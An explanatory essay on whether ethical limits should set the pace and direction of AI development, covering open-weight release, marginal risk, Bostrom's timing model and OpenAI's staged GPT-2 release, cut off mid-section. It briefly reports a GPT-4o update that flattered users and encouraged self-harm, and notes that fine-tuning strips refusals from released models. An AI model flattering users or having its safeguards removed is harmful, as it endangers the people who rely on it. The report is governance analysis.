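# Whether ethics should set the pace and direction of AI development, and how safety-first commitments work in open projects

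## What an ethics-first commitment is and what makes an AI project open

An ethics-first commitment is a developer's promise to meet an ethical or safety condition before it trains an AI model, makes the model more capable or releases it. Large companies, universities and volunteer groups have made such promises. Many of the companies now publish theirs in a safety framework, a document that lists the dangerous capabilities the company tests for and the steps it takes when it finds one. A capability is anything a model can do, such as write software or answer expert questions. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Most such arrangements are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of them into law.

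These commitments are harder to keep when a developer publishes its model for download, because it can no longer tighten the rules or switch the model off, as a company running a model as an online service can. Which promises the developer can keep therefore depends a good deal on when in the model's development each one takes effect.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces text. Developers set up a network of simple processing units and feed it an enormous amount of example text. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, which are numbers called weights. After training, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Bengio and colleagues divide the work into six stages, and an ethical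 condition can apply at any of them.

Developers begin by collecting text, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter the rest. A condition at this stage governs what the model is trained on. For example, the developer might leave out private or copyrighted material, or texts on growing dangerous pathogens. Filtering on this scale is error-prone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers may discover a bad filter only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to train again from scratch.

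The next stage is pre-training, in which the model works through billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Before pre-training starts, a developer that wants to limit how capable its models become can postpone the run, make it smaller, or tie it to a safety result from the previous model. But recent gains have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use, which a promise about pre-training alone would miss.

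Post-training turns the raw model into something useful. It includes fine-tuning, which trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the answers developers want and penalises the ones they don't. Developers use both to teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so a condition at this stage might set the share of such requests that the model must refuse. This training mostly leaves the model's underlying knowledge in place. Casper and colleagues note that developers find it hard to remove knowledge once a model has learned it.

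The developer then builds a product around the model, with a chat window, perhaps web search, and filters that block dangerous questions or answers. It releases the product to the public or to selected users, then watches how people use it and corrects faults. The conditions at these late stages are familiar: the developer must pass a safety test before launch, ban customers who break the rules, and withdraw a faulty version.

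### Pace, direction, release and use

Commitments also differ in what they restrict.

- A commitment on pace limits how fast capabilities grow. Example: a developer promises to train no stronger model until the current one has passed a stated safety test.
- A commitment on direction settles which capabilities a developer builds and which it leaves out. Example: a developer keeps texts about biological weapons out of the training data so that the model never learns from them.
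- A commitment on release governs who gets the model and when. Example: the Chinese company Z.AI had vetted security partners evaluate its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report.
- A commitment on use tells other people what they may do with the model. Example: the licence of BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, forbids a list of harmful uses.

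The GLM-5.3 example is a staged release, in which the developer gives access in steps, with a check between them, instead of publishing everything at once. A commitment like this delays public access but may not slow development, because the developer's engineers may already be training the next model while the finished one is being tested for safety.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

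People can use a closed model only through its developer's service. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, though its training data and training code may stay private. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, starting with models that nobody outside the company can use, followed by chat apps and programming interfaces, and then downloadable weights.

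*The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* (2024) says that anyone must be free to use an open-source AI system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. It was published by the Open Source Initiative, a body that certifies open-source software licences. The developer has to publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It must also describe any data it cannot share. Most downloadable models that people call "open source" do not meet this definition. Meta's Llama models, probably the best-known open-weight family, fall short because they come with restrictive licence conditions and without training code.

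A developer cannot meet the Open Source Initiative's definition and also forbid people to use its model for, say, surveillance, because the definition requires the freedom to use a system "for any purpose". BLOOM's developers published weights, data and code but chose a behavioural-use licence, which allows free use and sharing except for listed harmful uses. Bengio and colleagues therefore place BLOOM one step below their fully open level, which they reserve for releases with no use restrictions.

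Most developers of popular open-weight models do not attempt such restrictions. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, as of January 2026. Only 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy, while 61.4% had permissive licences, which let people do almost anything with the models. Even where a policy exists, it may not bind a user who never saw it or agreed to it, and if the developer pairs it with a permissive licence, the licence grants the rights that the policy is meant to withhold. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Llama models were used for Chinese military purposes despite a ban in Meta's licence terms.

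### What changes once the weights are public

Researchers who disagree about whether to publish powerful models largely agree that publication can't be reversed. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies. The hosting site can do a little more. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists the steps the company considers when users flag a model as high-risk, from making it less visible to disabling access altogether. These steps deter casual users but don't affect copies people have already downloaded.

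The developer also loses the ability to monitor how people use the model. Requests to a closed model pass through the developer's computers, so the developer can look for signs of abuse and cut off an account. An open-weight model can run on a laptop or a rented server with no connection to its developer. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that companies that specialise in hosting models know which models they run, so a developer may still be able to arrange some monitoring with them.

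Whoever holds the weights can also alter the safeguards. External filters are trivial to remove, since a user can run the model without them. Trained refusals are not much harder to remove. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful training examples can undo them, and even ordinary fine-tuning can weaken them by accident. People without the skill to do this can still misuse a model, because one capable group can strip its safeguards and repost it for everybody else. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and they identify modified open-weight image generators as the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

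Choices about training data are harder to get around, since a downloader cannot switch back on a capability the model never learned. But a user can still give the model the missing information when using it.

Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Users trick these models into answering forbidden questions, and where a company lets customers fine-tune a closed model through its service, that fine-tuning can override the safeguards. The largest open-weight models also take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that Tse and colleagues see the risk of misuse at the frontier as lying mainly with well-resourced actors. Their framework is partly an industry document, written by Z.AI with Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, but it recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones.

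### What open weights make possible

The properties that make open weights hard to control also produce their benefits, most plainly in research. Scientists who want to know how a model arrives at an answer often have to examine its internal computations, which an online service does not expose. A company may also change a closed model without notice, and then nobody can repeat earlier studies of it. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) gives this as a reason for testing only models with fixed, downloadable weights. Open weights also let outsiders check a developer's claims about bias or safety against the model itself. To find out whether a bias came from the training data, however, researchers need the data, and Kapoor and colleagues observe that most open releases leave it out.

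Local control matters most to organizations that handle confidential data. A hospital or bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending patient files or customer account data to another company. Others can adapt a model to a language with few speakers, which a commercial developer might never do, or run it where the internet connection is poor.

Cost is harder to generalise about, but *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) offers one comparison, on cancer-treatment decisions. The best closed model scored 0.372 for accuracy and the best open-weight model 0.325, with a 5.5-fold difference in cost. The closed model also recommended contraindicated treatments (ones a patient should not receive) more often. A hospital could reasonably choose either model. Developers who start from published weights save even more, because they skip most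 of the expense of building a model from scratch.

The argument about power concerns who decides how AI behaves. The maker of a closed model alone decides what it will and will not say. With open weights, other groups can set different limits, and smaller firms can compete without a large company's budget. Kapoor and colleagues accept this argument but think open models are unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply chips and computing power.

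Researchers disagree about how these benefits weigh against the risks. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, and that developers could get many of the same benefits by releasing models in stages or giving researchers and auditors special access. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, that closing access by itself moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern. Bengio and colleagues write that for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

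### Marginal risk

Much of this dispute is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. If a model explains something that any library book explains, publishing it adds little risk, even if the subject is alarming. Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard six steps for assessing marginal risk: name the threat, establish how large it already is, list the existing defences, look for evidence that open models make it worse, ask how easily new defences could follow, and state the uncertainties. For the models available in early 2024, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, and considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recorded a high-level consensus that risks from openness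 should be assessed in terms of marginal risk. The method has known gaps. It does not weigh added risk against added benefit, and it cannot account for dangers nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues stress that it can also allow a long series of releases, each only slightly riskier than the last, that together raise the total risk a great deal.

### Questions to ask of a commitment

Five questions make it possible to compare one developer's commitment with another's.

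- Who promised what? A promise to "prioritise safety" rules out nothing in particular. A promise to withhold a model that fails a named test does.
- At what stage did it apply? A rule about training data leaves its mark on every copy of the weights, whereas a rule about filters lasts only as long as the developer runs the model.
- What did it cost? The price may be money or lost time. It may also be lost capability, or research that outsiders could not do while they waited.
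- Who could enforce it? Often only the developer can, though a hosting site, a court or a regulator sometimes has a hand on the matter. No common standard governs open release, and Özcan and colleagues warn that one company can freely publish the kind of model another considers too dangerous to release.
- What happened? The developer may have kept the promise, changed it or dropped it, and the harm it feared may or may not have followed. This last part is often impossible to settle, because once the weights are out nobody has a full view of what people do with them.

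## The argument for settling ethical limits before capabilities grow, and the replies to it

Developers give something up when they promise to hold back a model or leave a capability out of it, so people who want such promises need an argument for them. The usual argument has four premises.

1. Some of the harms AI could do are irreversible.
2. People can control a technology most easily early on, before businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it.
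3. Most of the people who would bear the risk have never agreed to it.
4. Safety work takes time, and fast capability gains use that time up, because researchers have to start on a new model before they understand the last one.

Advocates conclude that developers should settle what a system may do before making it more capable, and should then use those limits to decide which capabilities to build and how fast.

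None of the argument's premises is enough on its own. Every new medicine could irreversibly harm someone, but regulators still approve medicines because trials have measured the risk and patients agree to take it. Advocates of ethical limits reply that nobody has measured the risk from advanced AI well or asked the people who would bear it for their consent. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström wants informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field), but concedes that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban.

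### Where the argument comes from

The premise that control is easiest early goes back to David Collingridge, whose book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) described the problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, changing it is easy, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, factories, jobs and laws depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For instance, when planners understood what cars did to towns, they had already built suburbs that people could hardly live in without a car. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg draws the political consequence that people with a stake in a technology rarely know about it when they could influence it most.

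The dilemma is a reason to act early, but it also explains why early action so often addresses the wrong problem. With open-weight models, the period when mistakes are easy to correct ends on the day the developer publishes the weights.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a partial solution in 2002. He thought people probably couldn't prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. His policy, differential technological development, was to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before biological weapons.

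In 2002, differential technological development was close to advice to speed AI up, though it is easy to read as advice to slow it down. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) reprints the original passage, in which Bostrom lists superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would agree, and wonders whether opinions just follow whatever danger people are discussing at the time.

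Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) restated the idea as a principle about the relative speed of different technologies. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues then adapted it for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). The paper uses climate policy as its precedent, since states have pushed low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier ones. It sorts technologies into four categories, which have fairly clear counterparts in AI.

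- Risk-increasing technologies do harm or make a catastrophe possible. A model that can design a pathogen would be one.
- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is an example.
- Defensive technologies lower the risk without changing its source, as when software finds and repairs security flaws before attackers can use them.
- Substitute technologies give a similar benefit with less risk. A hospital might use a narrow diagnostic model in place of a general one that also knows virology.

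The policy works only if somebody can foresee what a technology will do and can also affect when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible, even when a harmful technology has already spread widely.

### Pace and direction, present harms and catastrophe

The argument's conclusion combines a claim about the pace of AI development with one about its direction, and a person can accept either without the other. For instance, a developer could leave pathogen research out of its training data and still train as fast as it can.

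The objection that delay loses lives applies much more strongly to limits on the pace of AI development than to limits on its direction. Delaying everything by a year postpones a cancer drug along with a biological weapon, while leaving pathogen data out of a model mainly hinders the biologists who would have used it.

People also have different harms in mind. Biased hiring software and fake sexual images already have victims, and slower capability growth would do little for them because existing models are good enough to cause the damage. Rules on data, release and use suit those harms better. The case for a slower pace rests mostly on possible catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic or an AI system that people can't control. No such catastrophe has happened, so the evidence about these risks comes from tests, theory and forecasts.

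Researchers who work on present harms sometimes complain that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from those harms. It may, but public alarm about one danger can also make politicians more willing to act on another, and which effect is larger is an empirical question. The consent premise applies to present harms as well as catastrophic ones, since a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image did not consent to it.

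### A worked example: what a delay has to buy

Suppose that delaying advanced AI lowers the probability that it kills everyone. About 8 billion people are alive, and about 60 million of them die each year. (Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives 170,000 deaths a day, which comes to 62 million a year.) If advanced AI would have prevented some share of those deaths, a delay of t years breaks even when

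(fall in the probability that everyone dies) × 8 billion = t × 60 million × (share of those deaths that AI would have prevented).

The left side is the number of lives the delay is expected to save, and the right side is the number of people who die because of it. If AI would have prevented every death during a one-year delay, the delay has to lower the probability of extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million deaths divided by 8 billion people), say from 5% to 4.25%. If AI would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, 0.075 points is enough.

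| Length of delay | AI would have prevented all deaths | Half of deaths | A tenth of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.75 points | 0.375 points | 0.075 points |
| 5 years | 3.75 points | 1.875 points | 0.375 points |
| 10 years | 7.5 points | 3.75 points | 0.75 points |

If new treatments take ten years to get through clinical trials and reach everybody, a year's delay still moves the whole process back by a year. The loss is still the deaths that AI would eventually prevent in a year, so slow trials don't imply that the right-hand column is nearer the truth. The size of the loss depends on how much AI would eventually add to what medicine would have managed without it, and nobody knows that figure.

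The calculation leaves out several things, most importantly future people. If 100 billion future people count as much as people alive now, extinction means the loss of 108 billion lives instead of 8 billion, and the one-year threshold drops from 0.75 points to about 0.06. Faster progress has no comparable benefit in the distant future. *Differential technological development*, a compilation of writings on the subject, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who imagines replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. He says the nineteenth century would have been a lot more fun, and after that the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

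Counting quality of life, by contrast, raises the threshold. If advanced AI made everyone's life a tenth better, then in a year without it 8 billion people would each lose the equivalent of a tenth of a year, or 800 million years of life in total. At 40 remaining years per person, that is equivalent to 20 million deaths, which raises the threshold from 0.75 points to 1.

The threshold also depends on age, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old. If AI would have given each of them ten more years, while extinction would take 50 years from the average person (the 40 they could already expect plus the extra ten), the one-year threshold would fall to 0.15 points. But if AI reversed ageing, both groups would lose centuries and the threshold would stay at the original figure.

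The threshold also depends on non-fatal harms. A delay might spare people mass unemployment or pervasive surveillance, which lowers the threshold, but it also prolongs illnesses and poverty that AI might have relieved, which raises it. The calculation also counts the benefits of launching early as certain, although people enjoy them only if the launch doesn't kill everyone. Correcting for this at a 20% risk of extinction lowers the threshold by about a fifth, to 0.6 points.

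How much a year of delay reduces the risk depends on the starting risk and the speed of safety research, and much of the disagreement about delay is about those two inputs. If the risk starts at 20% and safety research removes a twentieth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by one percentage point, which exceeds the threshold even if AI would have prevented every death. If the risk starts at 2%, the same research lowers it by a tenth of a point, and waiting is worthwhile only if AI would have prevented less than about 13% of deaths.

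### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom works through a fuller version of the calculation and mostly favours speed. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

The simplest model assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below 97%.

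The limit depends almost entirely on the assumed life expectancy of 1,400 years. If successful AI adds only 20 years, so that people can expect 60, the limit drops to 33%.

The choice is seldom between launching now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research lowers the risk. The best waiting time, in years, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of launching today, and r is the continuous yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk. The yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁, which Bostrom sets at 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice in the model is to launch at once.

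If the starting risk is 50% and safety work removes 1% of the risk each year, the best choice under the formula is to launch immediately, since waiting reduces the risk so little. At 5% a year, the best choice is to wait 8.8 years and then launch with a 32% chance of killing everybody. At 20% a year, the wait is 7.3 years and the remaining risk is about 10%. At 90% a year, the wait is less than two years, because safety work has removed nearly all the risk by then.

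The formula overstates the harm of short delays. With 8 billion people alive, an annual death rate of 1/40 would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom's assumption gets the average remaining lifespan right, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people alive today are decades from dying. If the risk is 20% and falls by a twentieth each year, launching immediately is best under the formula, but waiting is better under the break-even sum, which uses actual deaths.

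In Bostrom's basic model, the optimal wait is longer if people care less about benefits far in the future, or if a person's thousandth year is worth less to them than their fiftieth. A better quality of life after the launch generally shortens the wait. Giving extra weight to the worst-off also shortens it, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. This last point complicates the consent premise, because people dying of diseases that AI might have cured have agreed neither to the risk of extinction nor to a delay.

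The paper's account of when a pause does most good is its most useful part for a developer deciding what to promise. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence and before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. He summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The model assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fast progress for perhaps a year, and diminishing returns after that. The best pause at this point usually lasts months or a few years.

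Another version of the model adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, but a system with, say, a 30% chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30% of the time. The best plan is then to launch soon if the system keeps passing and to keep working on it if it keeps failing. This plan does better than a fixed delay, which is a reason to prefer promises that depend on test results over promises to wait six months. As Bostrom acknowledges, it helps only if the people in charge will let a bad result stop a launch.

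### Replies to Bostrom

Critics have mostly objected to what Bostrom's model counts. Häggström objects that Bostrom, whose earlier work did much to make people care about the far future, leaves it out of a paper on extinction risk, and calls Bostrom's explanation for this "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström also thinks the model is wrong about living people, who want more than long and pleasant lives, including a future for humanity after they are gone. Häggström guesses that most people, if offered a thousand-year lifespan in exchange for even a 1% chance of extinction in 2030, would think the question mad. No survey data supports this guess, but Bostrom's model doesn't test the opposite assumption either.

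Another objection concerns a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom allows the risk figure to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then exactly as good as killing 97% of people for certain and giving the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would accept the second option, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the first is even worse, since it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

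Bostrom's defence is that a gain in life expectancy doesn't by itself make a risk acceptable, and the paper states that its analysis supports no particular policy. Those caveats are fair, but the surgery comparison appears without them, and people will remember it longer. Unlike AI development, surgery puts only one patient at risk, and that patient has consented.

An earlier paper, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021), reached a milder result with less dramatic assumptions. It weighed the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. Binder was surprised how easily it could be rational to accept a risk of a few percent, which is far below 97% but still far more than regulators would accept from a power station.

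### Whether the case for delay depends on favouring humans

Some utilitarians dispute the familiar argument for delay, that extinction would destroy an enormous future and so even a tiny cut in the risk is worth years of waiting. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being they produce, no matter whose it is. The argument holds for an asteroid that leaves nothing alive, but AI systems that wiped out humanity might go on to build a civilisation of their own, and if they were conscious, their well-being would count too. Anyone who still regards this as the loss of nearly all future value must be giving special weight to the human species, which utilitarianism does not justify.

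A utilitarian can reply that AI systems may turn out not to be conscious, or that a civilisation run by badly designed ones might be full of suffering. The objectors accept that either claim would save the argument for delay, but they say its advocates seldom defend one.

Most people are not utilitarians, though, and can comfortably accept the charge. Killing 8 billion people is wrong whatever replaces them, and the premise about consent was never utilitarian. The break-even sum doesn't rely on the species either, since it counts only people who are alive. The objection does weaken the step that added 100 billion future people and lowered the threshold to 0.06 points, because their weight now depends on who or what would live in their place.

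### Careful developers and careless ones

A developer that slows down alone may hand the lead to one that cares less. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could backfire, including work going underground or moving to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. If governments exempted national security, work could also move into military programmes, with less public oversight. Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival would still take bigger gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk. A reckless company with better safety techniques would presumably develop AI faster.

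How much this matters depends on the size of the lead. A company that is ahead can use some of its lead to take precautions and still stay in front, and Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive. It needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. A developer three months ahead can therefore promise eight extra weeks of testing and still keep its lead, but it can't credibly promise two years.

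Longer pauses need rivals to agree, so the AI company staff and executives who called for a slower pace in 2026 asked governments to act. Bostrom sketches a possible agreement for a situation in which American and Chinese projects are about equally advanced. Both would suspend large training runs for a fixed period, and inspectors would check that the biggest computing centres were idle, though either side could still run a covert programme.

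The objection is weaker for developers well behind the leaders, including many that publish weights, because they have no lead to give up. But their restraint also achieves less if a similar model is already available to download.

### Whether the technology will come anyway

Bostrom called the fatalist view the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If that is right, a developer that declines to build something dangerous only leaves it for someone else to build.

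Bostrom finds the conjecture plausible but rejects the conclusion. In passages from *Superintelligence* that *Differential technological development* reproduces, he argues that it matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also notes that scientists often use the futility argument against cuts to their funding, saying that researchers elsewhere will do the work anyway, but almost never use it against increases.

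Self-interest may explain this. A technology might give its inventor a small benefit but do a larger harm to everyone. An inventor who believes the harm is coming regardless may as well take the benefit. If several inventors reason this way, together they cause the harm that each thought was inevitable.

Sandberg looked at how past attempts to stop technologies turned out. American export controls on strong encryption largely failed in the 1990s because code is easy to copy and share over the internet. Decades of drug prohibition have left drugs widespread while drastically reducing scientific research on them. By contrast, a 1995 United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them in battle, and interest in them seems to have stayed low. Most countries also ban human reproductive cloning, though hardly anyone wants it.

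Although no ban in the survey was completely effective, Sandberg concludes that bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the incentives to get it are strong, and when many parties are involved.

Advanced AI falls on both sides of this divide. The computing centres that train leading models are hard to hide, but a great many people want the models. Published weights are much more like encryption software. By Sandberg's criteria, restraint is most likely to succeed before training and has very little chance once the weights are published.

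Imperfect restraint can still be worth having. Nielsen points out that people fit locks to their houses even though locks don't stop a determined burglar. Nielsen also suggests that opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of reactor so expensive to pursue that nobody developed them, even though no law banned them. Whether this left humanity better off is a separate question.

### Whether safety research needs capable models

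Probably the best objection to limits on training is that researchers can't study the failures of a system that doesn't exist. If the most useful safety work happens on the most capable models, researchers would spend an early pause studying the wrong systems. Some critics also predict that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would stagnate during a pause, with theories becoming accepted because nobody could check them against new models. Supporters of open release make a similar argument, that it helps safety research by letting outsiders study models they couldn't build themselves.

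An advocate of ethics-first commitments can accept much of this objection, because it rules out only a promise not to build a system. Under Bostrom's own model, it is better to pause between building a system and deploying it, and a promise to withhold a finished system until it passes a test creates such a pause.

Building first has risks, however. A finished model can leak or be stolen, and its developer can use it internally, so some of the danger comes before release. Commercial pressure is also strongest when a company has already paid for the training and customers are waiting. Bostrom's advice to slow down once the system is built assumes that the developer will still want to. The pause may also come too late, since researchers have not finished understanding the present models and could use an extra six months before the next one arrives.

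### Guesswork and disagreement about values

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems before people depend on it, while designers can still change it. Critics call it guesswork, and some past predictions support them. Writers predicted that the internet would confine everyone to an echo chamber, and later that AI-generated text would wreck democratic elections, but the evidence so far is more mixed in both cases. Critics also complain that ethicists who take grand forecasts seriously end up advertising for the companies that make those forecasts.

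Defenders reply that anticipation can be useful without predicting exactly what will happen. It can stay within a technological horizon, the range of futures people can reasonably understand from present AI systems and institutions. Within that range, defenders make conditional claims: if developers give a system a certain ability, in an economy arranged like ours, a certain harm becomes more likely. For example, a few large companies already control the platforms on which AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, would shop, search and book. Agents are therefore likely to concentrate power further unless somebody designs them differently. Designers can act on that claim, and it could be useful even if it never came true.

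The defenders also point to algorithmic discrimination. Researchers showed early on that careless use of machine learning in decisions would disadvantage minorities, and they proposed remedies. The damage has so far been smaller than readers of their papers might have feared, and the defenders credit this partly to the warnings. That explanation is reasonable but hard to verify, because the damage would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated.

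Whether setting limits in advance would work for superintelligence depends on how closely such systems resemble present ones and how much the world has changed by then. A developer can set limits more reliably for its next model, whose likely abilities it can estimate from the last one, than for a machine unlike anything that exists.

Foresight is of limited use if people disagree about what they want to avoid. Nielsen notes that values differ between cultures, between individuals and even within one person. People also disagree about what makes a technology defensive. A shield against nuclear missiles sounds defensive, but a country that has one may feel freer to strike first. In 2002 Bostrom listed surveillance as a technology that reduces risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. Some well-informed people have told Nielsen that brain-computer interfaces are obviously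 defensive, while others have said they are obviously offensive.

A complete ethical code that everyone accepts is therefore out of reach, but a developer needs much less than that. People who disagree about religion, privacy and the limits of free speech can still agree that a model shouldn't help someone release a pathogen, and a commitment can begin with the few limits that nearly everyone accepts. Where people disagree, the developer can at least settle who decides and how, as Häggström does by asking for majority consent. A developer that ships a model while waiting for consensus has settled these questions by default. Nielsen recommends having independent assessors from diverse backgrounds keep re-examining whether a line of work really lowers risk. That makes the limits revisable, which is hard to reconcile with publishing weights.

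### Speeding up defences and building resilience

The remaining critics share the worry about dangerous AI but doubt that restraint is the answer. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, such as vaccines, air filtration and secure software, and favouring ones that don't require trust in a central authority. Buterin agrees that ethics should guide the direction of development but puts far less weight on slowing it down. His approach is appealing because nobody has to police a ban and companies can make money selling protective products such as air filters.

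Nielsen's examples are a problem for this programme because it depends on telling defence from offence in advance. That is usually easy for familiar products such as flame-retardant building materials, but much harder for new technologies whose uses nobody has worked out. Nielsen also notes that this family of ideas relies on more technology to solve the problems technology creates, which shifts power towards the people who build it.

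In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over restriction. For example, email filters catch fraudulent messages whichever model wrote them, and hospitals can keep backup systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which gives institutions time to adapt. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure, so that one leak can defeat the whole policy. Their argument is welcome to anyone who publishes weights because it relies mainly on defences outside the model.

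The case for relying on resilience is weakest for harms that can't be reversed, since a society can't recover from its own extinction. AI may also spread faster than electricity did. Electricity needed wires and new factories, whereas a software company can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of users with an update. Resilience takes time to build as well. If a hospital network needs two years to replace its vulnerable software, the new defences will be ready in time only if the tools for attacking it take longer than that to arrive.

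## OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019

In 2019 the AI company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four steps over nine months, partly to give other people time to build defences. The episode remains the standard example of a staged release.

### What OpenAI built and why it held the model back

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. Given a few opening lines, it could continue for a page or more. When researchers gave it an opening about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a fictional evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who discovered them. Its text sometimes contained errors, such as fires burning under water, and only about half its samples on familiar topics were reasonable.

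OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, which listed the abuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts and spam. OpenAI published a research paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training data and the training code. In its 2018 Charter, it had predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published. OpenAI promised very little about what would happen next. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it would discuss the strategy again in six months. It did not describe the plan as a staged release until May.

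*Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis by Shevlane that draws on interviews with OpenAI staff, describes several motives for the staged release. One senior employee remembered people urging the company not to release the model before the November 2018 US elections. The decision was also partly symbolic, because the staff expected much more powerful models within a few years and wanted researchers to get used to holding work back. In January 2019, Google researchers mentioned "generating realistic, long articles" as an exciting use for a similar system, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject before anyone else did.

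Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's own report on the experiment, give the timetable.

| Month in 2019 | Version released | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data and a simple detector |
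| August | 774 million | First edition of the report and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report and a stronger detector |

### Whether readers believed the text

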